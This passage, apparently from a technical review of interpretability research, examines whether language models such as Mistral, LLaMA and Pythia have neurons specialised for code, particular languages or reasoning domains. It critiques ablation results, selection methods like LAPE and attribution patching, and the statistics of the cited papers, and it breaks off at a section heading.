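The difference in training data is harder to dismiss. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the *Pythia* models on the whole Pile, including its code from GitHub. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) used only parts of the Pile for *OPT*, and their list of those parts includes neither GitHub nor the programming forum Stack Exchange. OPT can still predict code (the 1.3B model's next-token accuracy was 70% on code and 51% on the Pile), but its training data probably contained far less code than Pythia's. That could affect how much its code neurons have in common with those for ordinary text.

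Pythia also connects its layers differently. In a standard block, the feed-forward layer receives what the attention layer has just added to the residual stream. Biderman and colleagues ran the two layers in parallel, so neither can use the other's output from the same block. This could easily change how the model divides its work between them, which would naturally explain, without involving dropout, why the two types of neuron are equally easy to prune selectively.

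The argument about features that share neurons applies directly only if dropout switched off individual hidden neurons during training. Zhang and colleagues report a dropout rate of 0.1 "throughout", except on embeddings, but that doesn't specify whether the hidden neurons were affected. The Hugging Face configuration for OPT-1.3B had a separate setting for dropout on activations, with a value of 0.0, which shijie-wu proposed deleting in *Remove unused `activation_dropout`*. If the original training used the same value, dropout never switched off individual hidden neurons in this model and probably acted on the output of the whole feed-forward layer instead. This evidence is indirect, because the file configures a later version of the model and not the original training code.

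*Galactica* (2022) reports that its model was trained with attention dropout of 0.1 as well as ordinary dropout of 0.1, so dropout wasn't confined to the feed-forward layers. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because attention dropout normally acts on the weights given to different positions, not on individual attention neurons.

To test properly whether dropout causes the difference, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same data, one with dropout on the hidden neurons and one without, and prune both. Until then, dropout is an interesting guess. The difference is also one of degree. Feed-forward pruning still opened a gap of 46.2 in Pythia, so a model can have neurons that are selectively important for code without dropout.

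### Nineteen kinds of text in Mistral 7B

Pochinkov and colleagues selected neurons for 19 datasets in Mistral 7B, because two datasets can't show whether neurons selected for code are specific to code or to technical text in general. The datasets included parts of the Pile, such as patents and emails, and question-and-answer datasets on biology, physics and chemistry. For each dataset, they deleted neurons until the model's next-token accuracy on it had fallen by 20%, then tested the model on the other datasets and on MMLU. They had to delete an average of 3.4% of the feed-forward neurons, or about 15,600, but the number varied widely.

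The paper's formula for choosing these neurons appears to be inverted. It divides activity on the reference dataset by activity on the dataset to be unlearned, then selects the neurons with the highest scores. A neuron with a mean absolute activation of 0.30 on code and 0.02 on general text would score 15 in Pochinkov and Schoots' method, but 0.07 with this formula. Used as printed, the formula would select neurons that are unusually inactive on the target. A misprint is more likely than a mistake in the experiment, because the deletions mostly harmed performance on the target and closely related texts.

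Part of the resulting damage matrix is below. Each figure is the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy:

| Text tested | Code neurons removed | StackExchange neurons removed | PubMed Central neurons removed | PhilPapers neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 76 | 96 | 97 |
| StackExchange | 86 | 77 | 95 | 98 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical articles) | 94 | 93 | 79 | 96 |
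| PhilPapers (philosophy) | 97 | 95 | 94 | 78 |
| EuroParl (parliamentary proceedings) | 99 | 97 | 96 | 44 |

Accuracy on related types of text generally fell together. Removing the code neurons reduced accuracy on StackExchange, where many posts contain code, but hardly affected accuracy on philosophy texts. Removing the PubMed Central neurons left the model with 65% of its original accuracy on professional medicine questions and 75% on medical genetics, but 98% on professional law. The medical questions are not laid out like journal articles, so the neurons must matter for more than that layout.

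However, removing the neurons for a type of text didn't always reduce accuracy on questions about its subject. For example, removing the neurons for FreeLaw, a collection of legal documents, left accuracy on professional law questions at 100%. Those neurons may respond to the standard phrasing of legal documents, which the model doesn't need to answer questions about the law.

The most striking result is that removing the PhilPapers neurons reduced the model's accuracy on EuroParl more than removing EuroParl's own neurons did, leaving 44% of it rather than 78%. Pochinkov and colleagues list this as a failure of the method. Language may explain it, since EuroParl contains many European languages while most of the Pile is English. If the PhilPapers sample included papers in French or German, the ratio would have picked out neurons for those languages along with neurons for philosophy. Repeating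 the selection with only English papers would test this.

The comparison is also less surprising than it looks because of the stopping rule. The experimenters stopped deleting EuroParl's neurons once accuracy on EuroParl had fallen by about 20%, so this pruning could not have lowered it much further. They deleted PhilPapers neurons until accuracy on PhilPapers had fallen by 20%, however far accuracy on EuroParl fell. The result is good evidence that the PhilPapers neurons aren't specific to philosophy, but it doesn't show that the method chose the wrong neurons for EuroParl. The same applies to code, where accuracy fell slightly further when the StackExchange neurons were deleted (to 76%) than when the code neurons were (to 78%). Deleting equal numbers of neurons for each dataset would allow a fairer comparison.

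Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. After the code neurons were removed, the score on abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original value. All the percentages for that subject are close to multiples of 1/28, which suggests the intact model answered 28 questions correctly, so the improvement would be five extra correct answers.

A target of 20% is also modest. In a vision model, Pochinkov and colleagues pruned until accuracy on a class of images had fallen by 50% and then by 80%, and the damage was much less selective at 80%. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still supplied too much information about the image. The damage to Mistral may likewise be less selective if pruning aims to remove most of its ability on one kind of text.

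### The same overlaps in an untrained network

Pochinkov and colleagues also measured how many of their top 1% of neurons each pair of datasets had in common, both in Mistral and in a network with the same architecture but random weights. Pairs with many neurons in common in Mistral also tended to have many in common in the random network, even though that network was untrained and none of its neurons could have specialised in medicine or code.

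This is possible because even a random neuron responds more to some inputs than to others. Suppose a neuron's random weights give it a large activation on the token " patients". That token is common in both PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central, so the neuron will score highly on both and add to their overlap. Thousands of such neurons can make the two datasets look closely related. The overlap then comes from the vocabulary the texts share, not from anything the network has learned.

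An overlap between two medical datasets in a trained model therefore does not by itself show that training produced medical neurons. The overlap must be compared with that in a random network. In Mistral, training reduced most overlaps and made the extreme ones less extreme, but related pairs, such as the two PubMed collections or the chat and forum texts from Ubuntu IRC and HackerNews, kept their overlaps or increased them. This difference is better evidence of learned specialisation, although the comparison used only one set of random weights.

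Pochinkov and colleagues instead interpret the similarity as evidence for a weak form of the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain small subnetworks well suited to its eventual task. Testing this would require Mistral's own starting weights. Another set of random weights has no particular connection to the trained model, so there is no reason to expect its thousandth neuron to resemble Mistral's. Similar inputs would produce a similar pattern of overlaps in both networks even if the hypothesis were false.

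The ratio used to choose neurons for pruning would also find "code neurons" in the random network. Only the ablations can distinguish these from neurons the trained model uses, because an untrained network has no coding ability to lose.

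## Removing neurons for languages and for academic subjects

Languages are a natural place to look for separable neurons because text purely in one language, such as French or Chinese, is easy to collect, and a model that loses one language can fail visibly by answering in another. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the lowest LAPE, the entropy score described earlier. They then set each language's neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language.

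In LLaMA-2, removing a language's neurons mainly harmed performance in that language. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. Ranking neurons by mean activation instead of how often they activated worked less well. For example, removing the Indonesian neurons chosen that way also harmed performance in Spanish.

They also asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 10:

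| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random neurons removed | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 | 2.99 |
| Language's own neurons removed | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 1.84 |
| Most harmful other set removed | 3.21 (Japanese) | 2.57 (Spanish) | 2.29 (French) | 3.01 (French) | 3.34 (Spanish) | 2.31 (Chinese) |

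For every language, removing its own neurons lowered its score the most, by 1.39 on average. Removing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63 on average, and removing random neurons made almost no difference. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score almost as much as removing the French ones. The separation between languages was only partial, in part because their sets of neurons overlap. The sets for the seven languages, including English, add up to about 34,500 neurons, but only about 23,000 of these are distinct.

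After the neurons for Simplified Chinese were removed, the model still gave a relevant answer when asked to describe the summit of Everest, but wrote it in a mixture of Traditional characters and English. Tang and colleagues also tried the reverse, raising a language's neurons to their average activation for that language. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, while the quality score rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. These neurons therefore affect the language of an answer much more than its quality.

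In the 70B model, the second of the 80 layers has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last ones convert it back into that language's vocabulary.

### Does removing language neurons affect answers to questions?

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that a neuron can be active for a language without being necessary for it. They score neurons by relevance, which starts from the model's output and divides the credit for it among the neurons, layer by layer. For each language, they choose neurons whose relevance varies in an unusually heavy-tailed way, with a few examples far from the average. They then set these neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and test it on multiple-choice questions:

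| Neurons removed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| LAPE: English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| LAPE: Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LAPE: Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| CRANE: English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE: Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE: Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
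| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Removing LAPE's neurons barely changed the results. Removing CRANE's did much more harm, but most of the harm wasn't specific to one language. English accuracy fell by 11.0 points without the English neurons and by 10.6 without the Vietnamese ones. Chinese accuracy fell by only 1.6 points without the Chinese neurons, less than when any of the random sets was removed. Only Vietnamese accuracy fell clearly more when its own set was removed than when the others were, and it dropped below the 25% that guessing would give.

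Le and Li summarise each result with a score called LangSpec-F1. If Δ is the fall in accuracy on the target language, Δ′ the largest fall on any other language, and S the target's original score, then

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′), recall = Δ / S

and LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Equal harm to two languages still gives a precision of 0.5, so a mask that does a lot of general damage can score well. On open-ended questions in English, the random mask scored 0.44 and CRANE's scored 0.53. Le and Li write that CRANE beat the random baseline in every multiple-choice setting, but their own table shows the opposite for Chinese (0.08 against 0.15).

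The comparison with LAPE may also be unfair. Every random mask did more harm than the corresponding LAPE mask on all three tests. Le and Li describe the masks as equal in size but don't give the sizes. Tang and colleagues' layer counts for this model add up to only 95 English neurons, out of about 352,000. Removing 95 random neurons seems unlikely to lower the MMLU score by three points, so the random masks may have been larger than LAPE's.

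Mondal and colleagues measured both perplexity and task accuracy, so their work links the two studies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on two tasks in English, then tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it must pick out the exact words in a passage that answer a question.

When Mondal and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE selects, perplexity rose but XNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, Llama's exact matches fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese, 38% to 23% in Hindi and 41% to 32% in Vietnamese. These drops don't fit the paper's conclusion that zeroing neurons doesn't significantly harm task performance, though the conclusion does hold on XQuAD for neurons chosen by the paper's own percentile score.

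The main aim was to improve performance in weaker languages by setting the language neurons to typical values for the target language, such as the mean. This didn't help consistently. XNLI accuracy rose by 0.6 points at most. On Chinese XQuAD, using the mean raised exact matches from 56% to 61% with one choice of neurons but lowered them to 10% with another. Fine-tuning the language neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random ones, though the attention layers were trained at the same time and may have accounted for most of the effect.

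This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' results, because a model can depend on a neuron whose value is already suitable, and changing that value won't help. Overwriting the activation also erases any variation from token to token. *Language Arithmetics* describes a method that keeps this variation by adding the neuron's average activation for the language to its current activation.

### A more direct comparison

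*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports both loss on held-out text and task accuracy for the same neurons. The researchers replaced each neuron's gate output with its average over the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this to the neurons LAPE identified lowered accuracy in the target language by 2.75 points on Belebele, a reading test, and by 6.96 points on school mathematics problems. Accuracy in other languages fell by an average of 0.07 and 0.88 points, respectively. These neurons can therefore matter for tasks, although the effects are modest.

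The researchers also propose a new way to choose neurons, by comparing the whole distribution of each neuron's gate outputs across languages. Ablating the 2,972 neurons that this method assigned to single languages raised the loss in the target language by 1.20 nats on average, which more than triples perplexity. Yet Belebele accuracy fell by only 4.94 points, or 22% of the model's margin over guessing. Tang and colleagues and Le and Li therefore seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. A model can become much worse at predicting text in a language while keeping most of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions in it.

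This study also has a better control than random deletion. The replacement values shifted the chosen neurons' activations by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, so the researchers shifted those of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by only 0.013 nats in both the target language and the others, so the harm depends on which neurons change, not just on how far their activations shift. The control isn't perfect, because a standard deviation may correspond to a larger contribution to the residual stream for some neurons than for others.

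The new method assigned almost no neurons to Chinese alone, and ablating those few raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by 0.01 nats. But ablating the 232 neurons assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Many of these shared neurons would presumably have looked specific to Chinese if the comparison had not included Japanese.

LAPE finds few English neurons at least partly because of how it selects them. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that a model's dominant language needs fewer. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* also reports that LAPE finds the fewest neurons for English. But in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage, while ablating those from the new method raised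 the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47 nats. Between 63% and 72% of the new method's English neurons have a negative average value on English text, so counting positive values would miss them.

LAPE also depends on using the gate output rather than the key activation, which is positive about half the time in every language. Selectivity is the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages. LAPE's selectivity fell from 22.8 to 4.5 when it was applied to the key activation. The new method's fell proportionally much less, from 274 to 194.

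### Large masks for languages and code

*Decodable But Not Detachable*, by Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, compares languages and code with academic subjects in the same three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. The first set of domains is English, code, Spanish and Chinese. For each domain, the researchers ranked neurons by their share of mean absolute key activation, set the top 2% to zero and measured the loss. They then subtracted the loss measured after zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

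| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.60 | Mean damage to the domain itself | Mean damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 nats | −0.012 nats |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 nats | −0.060 nats |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 nats | 0.006 nats |

These results show a strong double dissociation. In Mistral, removing a domain's neurons made perplexity on that domain about 29 times higher than removing random neurons did. A negative number in the last column means that removing another domain's neurons did slightly less harm than removing random ones. This is unsurprising, since neurons with a high share for Chinese contribute little on English.

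The widely differing ratios between the two columns mean little. The largest, 595:1, comes from dividing 3.37 by a number that rounds to 0.006. If the average damage elsewhere had been 0.02 nats, the ratio would have been about 170:1, though the result would have been practically the same. A small average can also result from larger positive and negative values that cancel out.

Most of the removed neurons didn't have a strong preference by the paper's standard. The four masks hardly overlap, so together they contain nearly 8% of a model's neurons. At most 1.14% of the model's neurons pass the 0.60 threshold, so at most about one in seven of the removed neurons passed it. The histogram and the ablation are therefore evidence about largely different neurons.

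The masks are also much larger than Tang and colleagues'. In LLaMA-2 7B, LAPE assigned 583 neurons to Chinese, or 0.17% of the total. Armstrong and colleagues removed about 12 times that fraction for each domain, and they write that their effects are much larger than those in earlier work. But smaller masks could also have large effects. Removing 0.5% of Mistral's neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats more than removing random ones did.

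Removing 2% of neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats compared with removing random neurons. Guessing evenly among Mistral's 32,768 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 nats. If the loss with random neurons removed was above 1.8 nats, which seems likely, the masked model did worse than even guessing. It must then have assigned high probability to the wrong tokens. It may have been predicting tokens from another language, or zeroing so many neurons may have pushed the later layers into an unusual state. Mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

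Armstrong and colleagues give two figures for how concentrated the effects are. In their list of contributions, removing 2% of neurons causes about 94% of the maximum damage across all four domains, but in their results the average is 72%. The lower figure is more plausible because Chinese in Mistral reached only 91.6%, even though they describe the damage as rising most steeply for Chinese and Spanish and most slowly for English.

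The damage rose with model size, and they also conclude from this that larger models depend more on these neurons. But the three models come from different families and also differ in training data and tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

The choice of domains probably made the separation look cleaner. They included Spanish without French and Chinese without Japanese, although these pairs had the most in common in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The control was a single random set of neurons, not matched for activity. The paper describes only one pool of about 49,000 tokens per domain and doesn't mention holding out any text for testing. Using the same text to choose neurons and measure the damage could inflate the results, though it is unlikely to account for effects of several nats.

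Armstrong and colleagues report that the selected neurons are scattered throughout each layer, leaving no large blocks of unselected neurons that could be compressed separately. We can learn little from this about how the model works, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged.

### Academic subjects

For the second set of domains, Armstrong and colleagues sorted questions into quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. No neuron had a share above 0.60 for any of these groups, but a simple classifier (logistic regression) trained on the model's internal activations identified a question's group with over 85% accuracy.

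The two results are compatible, because a classifier can combine many weak signals. Suppose that 100 independent neurons are each, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more active on biology than on law. A classifier using one of these neurons would identify the subject correctly 54% of the time, while one using their sum would be correct 84% of the time. Some of the classifier's accuracy may also come from style. All the elementary science questions came from two datasets of their own, so the classifier could have learned to recognise those datasets.

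Removing subject neurons reduced accuracy more on the subject itself than on other subjects, according to the averages in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. Beyond the effect of removing random neurons, accuracy fell by 0.121 to 0.181 on the subject itself and by 0.031 to 0.076 on the others. These figures seem almost certain to be proportions, which would make the losses 12 to 18 percentage points and 3 to 8 percentage points. The ratio was at most 2.4 in any model, so the separation is far from clean. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as flat, meaning that it was about as large on other subjects as on the subject itself, but their averages don't support that description.

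The written description doesn't quite fit these averages. Armstrong and colleagues write that removing three of the groups did similar damage on and off the diagonal, and that removing the elementary science neurons harmed every subject. Those effects alone would produce two similar averages. Either performance on elementary science fell especially far when its own neurons were removed, or removing the other groups had more selective effects than described.

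Sampling noise complicates this further. The first three groups came from 600 questions, about 200 each, so a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The data description lists 600, 225 and 225 questions, which add up to 1,050, but gives the total as 1,017. The preprint is also unfinished, with references to "Section ??" and a citation that reads "Title to be filled in".

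A more serious problem is that the experiment measured loss on continuous text for languages but accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. As the Belebele results showed, ablating language neurons can more than triple perplexity but lower accuracy by only five points. If Armstrong and colleagues had tested languages by multiple choice, the damage might have looked much smaller, and if they had measured loss on biology textbooks and court judgments, the subjects might have looked more separable.

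This would fit Pochinkov and colleagues' results from Mistral 7B, where removing the neurons for biomedical articles harmed answers about medicine much more than answers about law. They used whole articles to choose the neurons, not short questions, so the source of the text may matter. Broad groups could also hide narrower preferences. For example, a neuron that responds only to contract law could have a modest share for a group that also includes philosophy and economics.

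### Arithmetic without the code neurons

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the masked models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
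| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points compared with removing random ones. Removing random neurons itself changed accuracy by 5 to 8 points, raising it in Qwen and lowering it in the other two models, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is not in much doubt, because removing the code neurons also lowered accuracy by 12, 32 and 23 points compared with the intact models.

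The smaller differences are much less reliable. In Llama, removing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points compared with the random mask, which is about two standard errors. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the variation between models to how much Chinese mathematics each presumably saw in training. But they don't know the training data, and the pattern doesn't obviously fit. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, probably saw the most, yet removing its Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

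They conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons and not the English ones. In Llama, however, removing the English neurons also lowered the score by 13 points. It is also unclear what the "code neurons" respond to. The selection compared code only with ordinary text in three languages, so a neuron that responds to digits or equals signs would count as a code neuron. Writing out a calculation requires such symbols, even if it requires nothing specific to programming.

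Adding mathematical text as a fifth domain would show how many of the code neurons are shared with mathematics. Another test would be to remove the code neurons and give the model problems with every number and operation written in words, in both the question and the answer. If accuracy fell much less than before, the model probably depended on the code neurons for handling symbols. An equally large drop would strengthen the case for shared reasoning.

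### Do neurons separate where tokens do?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that neurons specialise by domain when the domains use different tokens. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese would repeatedly adjust some neurons while leaving those used for English largely unchanged. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them would adjust mostly the same neurons. This is a hypothesis, as they neither measured how far the tokens overlap nor trained a model to see what happens when the overlap changes.

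The best evidence that the neurons selected for a language depend on its script comes from *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, by Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues. They converted text in Hindi and other languages to the Latin alphabet and used LAPE to select neurons for each version. The two sets typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, even though the sentences were the same. The overlap was also low in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which translated the converted text fairly well, so poor handling of romanised text doesn't explain the result.

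Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their members, far more than expected by chance, so Verma and colleagues overstate the separation when they call these sets nearly disjoint. The script clearly has a large effect on which neurons LAPE selects, but some neurons respond to the language in either script.

Shuffling the words within each sentence, which keeps the tokens mostly the same, had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, the similarity often exceeded 0.7. Removing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. So at least some of the neurons that the model needs for Hindi are selective for it regardless of word order.

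Other results are harder to explain by tokens alone. English and Spanish share an alphabet, and code contains many English words, yet Armstrong and colleagues found that removing the neurons for one of these domains did almost no damage to the others. This is consistent with the hypothesis if a moderate difference in tokens is enough, but the size of that difference then needs to be specified.

The easiest test would be to measure how much token distributions differ between many pairs of domains and see whether the difference predicts the damage from removing neurons. The pairs should include closely related languages and narrow academic subjects, and the damage should always be measured as loss on continuous text. Serbian would be particularly useful because it is written in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Removing the neurons for one script should largely spare the other if the damage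 depends on tokens, but should harm both if it depends more on the language.

A training experiment could test whether using different tokens is what makes neurons separable. Researchers could split an English corpus into two halves with the same mix of topics, then give some words in the second half new token numbers, so that the model treats them as different words. They would train separate models with 0%, 50% and 100% of those words renumbered, then try to remove each model's ability to predict one half while keeping its ability to predict the other. The content and grammar would be the same throughout. If different tokens are the cause, separability should rise with the share of renumbered words. If it stayed low even at 100%, different tokens alone would not be enough to separate the neurons.

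## Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their activation

Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by average activation, and they concede that they might have chosen different ones using gradients. Also in August 2026, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda used gradients in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They report largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

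### How attribution patching works

The models that Han and colleagues studied have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so ablating each one separately would take over a million runs per question. They instead used attribution patching, a method from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), which estimates every neuron's effect from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation.

The method needs minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, the original might be "86 + 15 =" and the alternative "86 + 16 =", with the answers 101 and 102. Suppose the model has a single token for each answer. Its preference for the right answer on the original is then

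L = logit(101) − logit(102)

and the score for neuron i is

attribution_i = (z_i on the original − z_i on the alternative) × ∂L/∂z_i

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sums. The second is the gradient, which is how much L would change per unit change in the neuron's activation. Their product estimates how much L would fall if the neuron's activation on the original sum were replaced with its activation on the other sum.

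Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| F | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

If L is 3.0 in the intact model, giving D its alternative value should lower L to about 2.6. E doesn't distinguish between the sums. F does, but nothing later in the model uses the difference. G has a negative score because its original value makes the right answer less likely than its alternative value would. Han and colleagues kept only neurons with positive scores.

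They calculated the scores at the last token before the answer and added them up over all the pairs in a task, usually about 1,000. It doesn't matter which sum in a pair is treated as the original. If "86 + 16 =" were the original, D's difference would be −0.8, but its gradient would also change sign because L would be logit(102) − logit(101). The score would still be about 0.4, provided the gradient was about the same size on both sums.

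### What each method misses

Someone comparing average activations could easily overlook D, even though it helps the model choose between 101 and 102. Its mean over the two sums is 1.0, and if its mean on novels is also 1.0, no measure based on averages will distinguish arithmetic from novels.

Attribution patching would overlook a neuron E that has an activation of 6.0 on every sum and zero on everything else. If later layers need this signal to treat the text as a calculation, removing E might ruin the model's arithmetic. A ranking by activation would find E at once, but both members of a minimal pair are sums, so E's activation is the same on both. The pairs hold constant what distinguishes arithmetic from other text. Scoring only the last token also misses a neuron that contributes to the answer while the model reads the operands but is inactive at the equals sign.

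The gradient is also reliable only for small changes. Suppose D affects L only when D's activation is below 1.0, and in that range L falls by 2 for every unit D falls. Moving D from 1.4 to 0.6 would lower L by 0.8, but the gradient at 1.4 is zero, so D would score zero. One solution is to average the gradient over the path between the two values. The gradient is 0 for half of this path and 2 for the other half, so the average is 1 and the score is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which equals the actual fall in L.

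This refinement uses integrated gradients. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) adopted it in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* because they thought the simple estimate was often inaccurate. They warn that even the refined estimates are better at ranking a model's connections than at measuring the size of their effects. Han and colleagues used the simple version, so their ablations are stronger evidence than their scores.

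### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The 46 tasks were:

- 8 language tasks, such as choosing "stand" or "stands" to agree with a subject
- 20 formal reasoning tasks, of which nine were arithmetic, four were logic, and seven were code and simple algorithms
- 9 physical reasoning tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks
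- 9 social reasoning tasks, such as how someone feels after losing a competition

They included a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, although they acknowledge that for many tasks nobody has checked which network people use.

For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the four groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

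These sets of neurons are less separate than "distinct" suggests. A Jaccard index of 3.0% means that two tasks in different domains share about 6% of their neurons. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would have an expected index of 0.05%, so the overlap across domains is about 60 times chance. Tasks within a domain share about 23% of their neurons, so most of the neurons that matter for one task aren't among the most important for another task in the same domain.

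The neurons for all four domains were mainly in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers, which fits the idea that a model first analyses the wording and then reasons about the content.

### Removing the neurons

Han and colleagues ran the ablation on every ordered pair of different tasks. They took the top neurons for the first task and, while the model performed the second, replaced their activations with those from the second task's alternative input. For instance, neurons chosen for a code task would receive their "86 + 16 =" values while the model was answering "86 + 15 =". They never tested a set of neurons on the task it was chosen for, so damage within a domain always shows that the neurons matter for more than one task.

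Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The results for each domain were:

| Source of the neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
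| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the largest drop and supplies 380 of the 580 ordered task pairs within domains (its 20 tasks make 20 × 19 pairs). The language tasks make 56 pairs, and the physical and social tasks make 72 each. If each domain counts equally, the average drop is about 19 points within domains and 2.4 across them. The ratio falls from about ten to about eight, so the damage is still clearly selective.

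The evidence for specialisation is weakest for social reasoning. Removing social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 points, compared with 3.7 points for removing neurons from other domains. Neither statistical test of social ablation was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.074 and 0.146), whereas both tests were significant in the other three domains.

The replacement value had a large effect on the damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared three kinds of ablation, and the drops on other tasks in the same domain were:

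| Source of the neurons | Alternative-input value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing a neuron's value with one from an alternative input removes information and also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the experimenters used the mean or zero instead, the model kept most of its accuracy. These neurons can therefore change many answers, but the rest of the network can usually produce the right answer without them. The damage was still selective, with drops of only 0.6 or 0.7 points in other domains under either method.

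Han and colleagues also asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. This demonstration used only that one question, and they zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain. With the language neurons zeroed, the model made grammatical errors but correctly answered that the heated band would pull back less strongly. With the physical reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

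### Could wording explain the groups?

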